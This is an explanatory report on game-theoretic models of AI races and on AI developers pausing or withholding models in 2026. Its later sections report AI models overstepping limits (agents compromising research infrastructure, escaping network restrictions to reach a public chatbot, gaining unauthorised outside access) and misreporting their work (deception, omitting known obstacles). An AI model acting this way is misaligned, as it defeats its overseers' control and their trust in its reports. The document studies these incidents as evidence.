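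Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

- **Sharing evidence and reasoning.** This may resolve the disagreement, but it can take a lot of time, the information may itself be dangerous, and people who have seen all the same evidence can still disagree.
- **Allowing for the curse in one's own judgement.** Before acting, each member asks what it would believe if everyone else had decided against. In one of the paper's examples, the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1.
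- **Deferring to the group in action.** A member can keep its own opinion but follow the law, an institution or a majority vote. If voting is impossible, it can act only if it thinks a majority would agree.

A vote would make a large difference in the example, because a majority would approve the unsafe method only if at least three of the five developers were wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. Scientists have waited for a group decision before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February.

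If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes anyone who gave up that ability because they thought acting was a bad idea. A developer that had yielded could lose its vote this way, leaving the decision to the more optimistic companies. There is also a case for including everyone the decision would affect.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* acknowledges that people who defied their peers have often done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. It replies that successful mavericks may be more memorable, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses the paper's concession to argue against its principle. This objection seems weaker for AI developers, which face strong commercial pressure to act and could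 do irreversible harm.

The curse can also make a group act too rarely if any one member can block the others. If an agreement to stop needed every developer's consent, for example, a single company that underestimated the danger could prevent it. A company that yields on its own doesn't block anyone, so the curse is a much stronger reason for caution about deploying than about yielding.

### What a rival's decision to stop reveals

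If a rival stops without explanation, it may have found something that the remaining developers haven't. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models a similar problem in commercial research, in which two firms race for an invention that only the winner profits from. Each firm pays to stay in the race and has some private evidence about whether the invention is feasible. It can see whether the other firm is still racing, but not the other firm's evidence.

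While both firms continue, each assumes that the other's evidence is at least good enough to justify staying. When one leaves, the survivor can infer from the timing how bad its rival's evidence was, and it becomes more pessimistic. If it was already close to leaving, it leaves immediately and regrets not having left sooner. The paper calls this the survivor's curse. It explains how two firms with quite different costs can abandon a project at almost the same moment, which would rarely happen if they could see each other's evidence.

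The same reasoning applies to a shared fault in AI training. Suppose Alder still thinks there is a 20% chance that its methods and Birch's are flawed, so its own risk is 10%. It believes Birch has a 60% chance of stopping if the methods are flawed and a 15% chance if they are sound, for example because it runs out of money. If Birch stops, the chance that the methods are flawed rises to 50% and Alder's risk rises to 25%. If Birch had a 45% chance of stopping even with sound methods, its stopping would raise Alder's risk only to 12.5%.

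Birch's exit also lowers Alder's threshold. If Birch stays out and no third company is close, the threshold is 7%, which is the 2% risk that remains when nobody deploys plus the 5-point premium. Alder should then stop even if it learns nothing from Birch's exit, because its original risk of 10% is above the threshold.

The analogy with commercial research fails in several ways. In the economists' model, bad news makes the prize less likely, so a firm that cares only about profit has a reason to leave. But a misaligned system can still make a lot of money before it does any harm, and most of the harm would fall on other people. A company that cared only about profit might therefore respond to a rival's exit by speeding up.

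Exit is also permanent and visible in the model. An AI developer can keep its trained system and resume later, so it gives up less by stopping, and the stop is weaker evidence of a serious problem. Its rivals may not even notice, since Moscarini and Squintani themselves say that competitors are unlikely to observe a temporary suspension. If the fault comes from something only Birch did, its exit is no evidence about Alder's system.

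In the model, a firm that leaves may realise that it was too pessimistic if its rival carries on, because the rival now has both firms' evidence and still thinks the project worthwhile. In an earlier version of the paper, *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2007) found that pessimistic firms can leave too early, resulting in too little research from society's point of view when society strongly prefers early results. But when an AI developer yields, its rival's decision to continue is evidence of safety only if the rival would have stopped on learning of a serious danger. The rival may not know why the developer yielded, or may not care.

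Firms in the model hide what they know because their rivals could profit from it. A developer that yields for safety reasons has an incentive to disclose what it knows. Alder had this incentive when its test exposed a fault that Birch might share. If the developer publishes the test and the finding, leaving out details that would help someone cause harm, its rivals don't have to guess why it stopped.

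## Why do developers that would rather stop keep going?

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said they would welcome slower progress. Hassabis suggested "a slightly slower pace" so that society could prepare, and Amodei replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." When asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis said, "I think so." Neither offered to slow down alone. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Hassabis thought a pause would need international collaboration, and that Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

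Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks, but they present Amodei as agreeing to a pause. He had agreed only to a slower pace, and he later called a pause undesirable. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* quotes Hassabis as saying, shortly before Davos, that it might be good that progress was "not as fast". Shortages of parts such as memory chips were holding developers back at the time. A shortage slows everyone at once, so no developer has to slow down first. Without one, a developer that wants to slow down has to consider what its rivals will do.

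### Why close rivals cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − safety

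If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance that it causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. After a disaster, every team gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

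A team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI is more likely to fail. At the model's equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The table shows the risk of disaster when the maximum capability is 2, which means that dropping all precautions can make up for a capability gap of half the full range.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
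|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these cases, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take less care to compensate. If they know everyone's, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster.

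This result doesn't hold in every race. Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. The leading American AI companies are only a few months apart and can see each other's products, so they are closer to the dangerous case.

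The formulas also support the argument for pausing from behind, although Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss withdrawal. When capabilities are public, the second of two teams never wins, but the leader takes risks only to stay ahead of it. If the second team visibly withdrew, the leader could take full precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk would fall from 23% to zero, and the second team would be better off because it would get 0.5 for certain instead of with a 77% chance. At an enmity of 1, the second team would gain nothing by withdrawing, since it gets 0 whether the leader succeeds or fails.

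### How far a race goes when everyone can see

Teams in the Armstrong model make one choice and can't stop. Fudenberg and Koh's model adds time, with two firms improving their technology at the same steady rate until each decides to stop permanently. A firm that has stopped still earns money from what it has built, but its profits shrink if its rival continues. A disaster would wipe out both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate of disaster at any moment, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both have stopped.

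Each firm compares the growth rate of its profits with the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that is level with its rival can increase its profits at a rate of 0.8 a year by continuing, partly by taking business from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and rises exponentially, reaching 0.8 after about three and a half years. At that point a firm would stop even under the most favourable assumption about the competition, that its rival's technology will stay at its current level.

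The race can go no further than this frozen-rival stopping point if each firm is rational, knows the other is, and sees a stop immediately. Suppose Alder and Birch both reach this point and Alder stops. Birch's rival is now frozen, so Birch stops too. Alder can predict this, so it can stop without fear of being left behind. Depending on how bad it is to fall behind, the firms either stop together at this point or stop one after the other before it.

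Competition still makes the outcome worse. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after about 1.9 years, when the hazard was only 0.43. The limit of 0.8 isn't safe either, because it means a 55% chance of disaster within a year. Firms in the model care only about their own profits, so the faster those profits grow, the more danger they accept. A developer that also cared about everyone else would stop earlier.

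### When rivals find out late

When one developer stops, its rival may not find out immediately. Until it does, the developer that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the hazard. In the paper's main example, if both developers stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race until disaster, each can expect 1.2 years' worth. If one stops and the other never notices, the one that stopped gets only 0.7.

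If detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping alone. There is then an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, though there may be others in which they stop. In this example, the average detection lag would have to be at least 15 years, because stopping together is so much better than racing. The example assumes a hazard of 1, or a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If the hazard were only just high enough for the firms to want to stop together, the lag would have to be at least about five years. Slow detection alone therefore doesn't explain endless racing in this example.

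Shorter lags can still delay a stop. Each firm wants both to stop but would prefer to stop second, because it can get ahead before it notices that its rival has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition. If the average lag is one week, stopping second is worth about 0.14 years of profit more than stopping first. But each firm loses about the same amount for every extra week that both keep racing, so it isn't worth holding out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if detection is fast enough, the race on average overshoots the upper limit by an amount of the same order as the detection lag.

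### When a rival may never stop

A developer may also suspect that its rival wouldn't stop under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a "crazy type", but a developer that sincerely believed its AI was safe might behave the same way. They show that the outcome depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions.

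With the main example's numbers and an average detection lag of two years, trust falls into three regions:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together immediately, but they may also race forever. Neither is willing to go first.
- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to hold out. Two rational firms could still race forever, but the chance has a limit, which is about 4% when trust is 50%.

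The trust required depends heavily on the danger. If the hazard were 0.55 instead of 1, the firms would gain less by stopping, and they would be certain to race whenever trust was below about 44%. Even when trust is high, disaster can still be likely. If each firm has an even chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is, and the race then continues until disaster whatever the other does.

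Faster detection can help or hurt. It helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it can undermine a plan to stop together on an agreed date, because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. The faster that news arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for it, and if both wait, neither stops. The table shows what happens in the main example when trust is about 8%.

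| Average detection lag | What can happen | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | The firms stop together, or race forever | Waiting for proof would cost too much |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | The firms race forever | Waiting for proof is cheap, but stopping first is still too costly |
| Less than 7 months | A firm may be willing to stop first | A rational rival would soon follow |

Improving monitoring can therefore end cooperation at first and restore it only after further improvement. In this example, that happens only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection doesn't make a race certain, and below about 5%, even the fastest detection can't prevent one. Developers that trust each other reasonably well have little reason to fear better monitoring, but if they hardly trust each other, a modest improvement may not be enough to prevent a race.

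### What the model leaves out

The model's most important limitation for questions about yielding is its assumption that neither firm's technology is safer than the other's. In the model, a firm that stops first hopes its rival will follow, but a developer that yields may want its rival to continue because the rival's system is safer. In a slightly modified version of the main example, the hazard is 1 while both firms race but would drop below 0.5 if only the safer rival continued. The other firm would then do better by stopping than by racing forever, even if its rival never noticed or stopped.

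*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that both firms know exactly how the hazard grows, whereas real developers have private and uncertain evidence about alignment. If a test convinces Alder that the danger is high, but Birch hasn't seen the result, Birch may keep going long after Alder wants to stop. Alder could mistake this for recklessness. Alder's decision to stop could also make Birch more cautious, as in Moscarini and Squintani's research race. *Racing to Ruin* has no such effect because neither firm has anything to learn about the danger.

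Stopping is permanent in the model, so a firm that detects that a rival has stopped can rely on it. A real developer can resume after stopping, which makes its decision to stop less reassuring to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh leave this possibility for future work.

In a variant of the model, the danger remains after development stops, as it might if a company kept using a misaligned system. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard, so firms have less reason to do it. The race in the earlier example could last at most three and a half years, but with the same numbers in this variant, its length would have no upper limit. A developer that halts its next training run but keeps a dangerous system in use would get much less of the benefit that makes stopping worthwhile in the main model.

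### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

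Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. This risk was proportional to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The incentives resembled those that worry AI developers. In an average race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe once against someone who always chose Safe would win the race and could expect about 99. Participants in this group chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same as in the 60% group and less than the 64% in the 10% group.

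The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference, and participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048).

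This is weak evidence. Without an adjustment for participants' first choices, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. In simpler versions of the analysis, the effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly so. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

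The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Participants had 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Even this link was less certain in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, where the odds were about 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and may not show what caused the choices.

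If laggards tend to take more risks, a leader can't count on them to follow the advice to pause when behind. But the experiment doesn't show that the advice is wrong. The advice is for a race in which a catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the laggard. In the experiment, a player who was behind could gamble without endangering anyone else, and would lose nothing from a setback unless they had first caught up. Participants also had no way to withdraw so that their opponent could slow down.

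### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem?

Transformer describes the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Each would also gain by breaking an agreement to stop, so the agreement needs enforcement. In a coordination problem, by contrast, each side wants to stop if it is confident the other will. The main obstacle is then doubt about what the other side will do, which inspections could help to reduce.

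Developers in either game would say they want everyone to slow down, so the statements at Davos don't show which game they are in. Asking whether they would keep going if every rival had verifiably stopped would reveal more.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an agreement would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break it and reach superintelligence first. The commentator Hunter Ash, who rejects most AI safety concerns, adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that in the safety camp's own view, building AGI is the same as using it. A side that kept its promise would have no way to retaliate. Ash thinks deterrence could work only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%.

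*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that a much lower chance would be enough. Racing against someone who has stopped offers a chance of victory and a chance of catastrophe. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe would be a loss of D, stopping is better when:

chance of catastrophe > W ÷ (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a coordination problem once the risk is above 10%. If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. The dispute is therefore partly about how much developers value winning. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But a commenter replies that winning could be worth a great deal to the decision-makers, since superintelligence might save them from ageing and death.

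A side can't lose to an opponent that has stopped, so how bad losing would be doesn't affect the level of risk above which both sides would rather stop together. It does affect how sure a side must be that its opponent will stop before it stops too. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth -9. If losing is worth -1, a side should stop if it is at least 44% sure that its opponent will. If losing is worth -3, it needs to be at least 62% sure. Fear of losing to an opponent can therefore keep a race going even when both sides would rather stop together.

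The race may also change from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem as the danger grows. Fudenberg and Koh argue that when the danger is low compared with the profits from progress, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but at higher levels of danger it wants to stop if its rival stops. With the growth rates in their main example, both firms benefit from racing while the hazard is below 0.25. They face a prisoner's dilemma between 0.25 and 0.5, and a coordination problem above 0.5. Enforcement would therefore matter most at moderate levels of danger.

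Developers that disagree about the risk may face different incentives. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and Alder puts the risk at 20%, Alder will stop if it is confident enough that Birch will too. But if Birch puts the risk at 5%, it will keep going even if it is certain that Alder has stopped. More trust won't make Birch stop unless it also raises its estimate of the risk.

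## What happened when developers held back in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back a finished model in 2026 and paused or postponed some of their training, and Meta delayed a release. None of them is known to have done so to let a particular competitor go first. GPT-6.1 Astra was the only model withheld mainly because it had behaved badly in alignment tests. These cases are still the best available evidence of what a leading developer loses by holding back and how its rivals respond.

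### Mythos, February to June

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release for about four months, mainly out of concern about what people could do with it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to OpenAI's later decision to offer GPT-6 Astra only to businesses at first, so that those businesses could deal with security weaknesses.

Amodei later estimated that the wait had probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". A developer has a commercial lead while customers can't buy anything as good elsewhere, and Anthropic gave up some of that time by not selling Mythos to most of them. Restricting sales didn't necessarily shrink its technical lead, because a developer can still use a restricted model itself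 and keep building the next one.

The size of the lead is Amodei's own estimate, but a large commercial cost is plausible. On 3 September, about three months after the general release, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic had called for a coordinated industry-wide slowdown before releasing Mythos, according to a timeline by The Next Web. It released the model anyway and then filed for a stock market listing.

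### OpenAI's summer pause

After finding on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with restrictions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. In August the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking.

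Altman disclosed the training pause on 18 August. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety and alignment, which Axios took as a sign that Astra was showing some misalignment. OpenAI launched Astra 16 days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model's training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips.

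The pause seems to have done OpenAI little harm. According to The Next Web, the company's computing power "moved rather than stopped". Three days after the launch, OpenAI claimed that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). The pause may also have helped the company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

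It is less clear whether the pause made Astra safer. OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both findings could be correct, since a model may respect limits more often in ordinary work and still go further when it does cross them. Judging whether the pause worked would have required results from the same tests before and after it.

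Meta's delay is harder to assess. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. His remark is weak evidence of how long the delay lasted or what caused it.

### Anthropic's argument that it didn't need to pause

Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report. In it, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described in the report. It said these safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

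The reasoning is sound, because a pause gives a developer time to put protections in place, and a developer that already has them gains less from pausing. But the argument depends on Anthropic's own judgement that its safeguards work, and it applies only to models running with those safeguards on. That summer, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests in which the company had deliberately switched off their normal cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

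By 1 September, Anthropic had disclosed that it had also paused some training. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Fortune (2026) reports that the transfers began in April and that Anthropic also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

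Anthropic required each reassigned team to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued for roughly this kind of pacing, in which developers take enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety instead of waiting for a fixed period. She considered OpenAI's pause a positive sign.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI came closer than any other developer to the choice that Alder faces in the invented cases. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without checking with the user. Mint also reports that the model relied on external tools when it was unsafe to do so.

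Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" in these areas (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another way, giving up less readily on difficult tasks. The two results may be connected, since a model that persists more at a task may be less likely to stop and ask for permission.

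On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more protections. It said the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, so the pause and the cancelled release had separate causes.

Both pauses ended within two months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after it had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. This suggests that much of the work on GPT-6.2 Astra was done before the pause, or that the pause left time to finish it.

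Customers got a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the improvement in alignment looks modest. According to the safety report thezvi quotes, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much better the new model is than the one OpenAI shelved. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably kept OpenAI from releasing a model less aligned than GPT-6 Astra, but there is little sign that GPT-6.2 Astra is more aligned. thezvi thinks that even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the models are becoming more capable and the tests less reliable.

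OpenAI later cited the September pause in arguing for common standards. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI said that the pause had hurt the company competitively and that shared rules would let developers be careful without falling behind. The pause probably did some harm, but a company making this argument has a reason to emphasise it. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The pause didn't cause OpenAI to put off its stock market listing until 2027, because Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing about a week before the incident that led to the pause.

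### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

Anthropic's November announcement combined several measures:

- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It put the general release of new frontier models on hold.
- It said it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.
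- It began moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly because it wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no safety incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic was therefore not responding to a bad finding about a particular system. It could not have tested the delayed model, which it had not yet trained.

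Anthropic says it is using the delay to improve security and safety. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and Mathur reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before adopting major new training methods, it also checks whether they are safe and how easily people can monitor the resulting models. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

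### Too small, or too convenient?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", given how close together the leading American companies are. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. In Lifland's model, described earlier, the delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its market position during a delay while research elsewhere in the company and at its rivals continues almost as before.

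Lifland's figure for the delay doesn't include the staff transfers, which may matter more. Anthropic is moving people, including some senior leaders, off the teams that build its models. The dozens who moved earlier did so indefinitely. If more than 100 others also stay away from capability work, Anthropic's progress could still be slower long after pretraining begins.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of what Amodei thinks may be necessary. He has proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

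Critics also suspect that safety and commercial interest coincided. Anthropic made the announcement 11 days after its shares began trading, when it already had the highest-scoring public model on a widely used index. It was also under pressure from safety advocates. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on AI systems that build better versions of themselves, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

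In a response to Amodei's essay, thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is constrained by circumstances that aren't obvious from outside. This fits the year's record better than the view that the delays were only for show. If Anthropic could have sold Mythos safely, it would have had little commercial reason to keep it from most customers for four months. But no developer in 2026 gave up enough to show what it would do if restraint threatened its place among the leaders.

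### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, shortly after the announcement. Several other things could have moved the price, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution.

One was Anthropic's upcoming addition to a stock market index. Index funds have to own the shares in the index they follow, so they buy a company's shares when it joins. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that the index provider MSCI had already said it would add Anthropic at the close of trading on 30 November. Index funds tend to buy near the close, so they probably didn't cause the jump at the opening, but other investors may have bought early in the hope of selling to them. Wang's (2026) *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* reports an estimate that index funds of all kinds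 could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in its first month.

Rumours may have contributed too. The weekend before, AI insiders had discussed an unconfirmed claim that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

The share price was also swinging widely. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed 64% higher, at $121.04, on 3 December. They rose 8.3% on 3 December alone, when Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its main index. With swings this large, we can infer almost nothing about the delay from a 7% rise on one morning. At most, the rise suggests that investors didn't expect the six-week delay to do the company serious harm.

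Investors had reacted differently in September. AI companies' shares fell on the Monday after Amodei published his first essay on slowing down and Altman agreed with him, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. Investors may worry more about an industry-wide slowdown, which would reduce spending on chips and data centres, than about one company taking an extra six weeks. But this is only one more day of trading, and President Trump had also rejected a slowdown that weekend.

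### Did anyone yield or assist?

No developer is known to have held back its own system in 2026 to let a competitor go first. OpenAI came closest when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it kept selling GPT-6 Astra, offered the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and had a replacement ready within weeks. OpenAI also says it doesn't know whether its rivals' standards are comparable to its own, so it could hardly have concluded that one of their systems was safer.

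Both companies said they didn't mean to stop. Altman wrote in September that pacing did not mean stopping, and Amodei called a pause undesirable in his November essay. Anthropic's training delay is also shorter than the few months that often separate the leading companies, so the company could reasonably expect to stay near the front.

Nobody is known to have helped a rival either. The closest anyone came was publishing information that any developer could use. OpenAI released figures showing how its models' perplexity had changed over time, to help the industry agree on a common measure of progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the figures come from the company's internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

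In other respects the companies made it harder for competitors to benefit from their work. OpenAI strengthened GPT-6.2 Astra's protections against distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs, and Anthropic added similar protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic also plans to move more of its research into secure clusters to protect its training methods. These measures are consistent with caring about safety, since they also keep powerful techniques from careless developers. But a company would have to make exceptions to help a careful rival.

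### Did rivals slow down?

Rivals mostly carried on. The table shows what they did during each of the longer delays by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Who held back, and when | What rivals did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Caught up with much of its lead, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI, July to early September | Anthropic said it didn't need a similar pause, then disclosed narrower pauses of its own |
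| OpenAI, late September to mid-November | Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, and Google released three Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | OpenAI proposed common limits the same day but announced no matching delay |

Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day news broke of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept the price the same and claimed the model was more than 30% faster than the previous version. A company can't prepare a launch in a day, so this wasn't a response to OpenAI's decision, but it does show that Anthropic saw no reason to wait.

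In January, Hassabis had said he would welcome a slightly slower pace, but Google released models faster than any other leading developer that autumn. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon around the end of September and made it widely available in mid-October. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, making four models in about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

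There is no good evidence that Google sped up because OpenAI had paused. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* describes Argon as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after months of leadership changes at Google's AI laboratory. Google would have had that reason to hurry even if OpenAI had not paused. It must also have trained at least some of these models before OpenAI's September pause. Release dates are also a poor guide to how fast a company is training its next system.

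The delays also didn't push either company out of the lead. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) gives scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Neon 61 and Carbon 60. OpenAI had cancelled a flagship model and paused training, but it was still one point ahead of Google, which had just released four models. OpenAI's lead over Google might have been larger if it had not held back, so the scores don't show that the delays had no effect. They do suggest that a leading developer can delay for several weeks and keep its position.

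OpenAI announced a pause in August that Anthropic partly matched, but each company was dealing with incidents involving its own models. Either might have acted the same way if the other had done nothing. The clearest example of one company following another is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and that promise didn't require either company to delay a model.

None of this shows how rivals would respond to a developer that actually let them go first. The developers that held back in 2026 said they would continue, and OpenAI usually resumed within weeks, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop for good. A competitor that slowed down in response would have risked falling behind once the other developer resumed.

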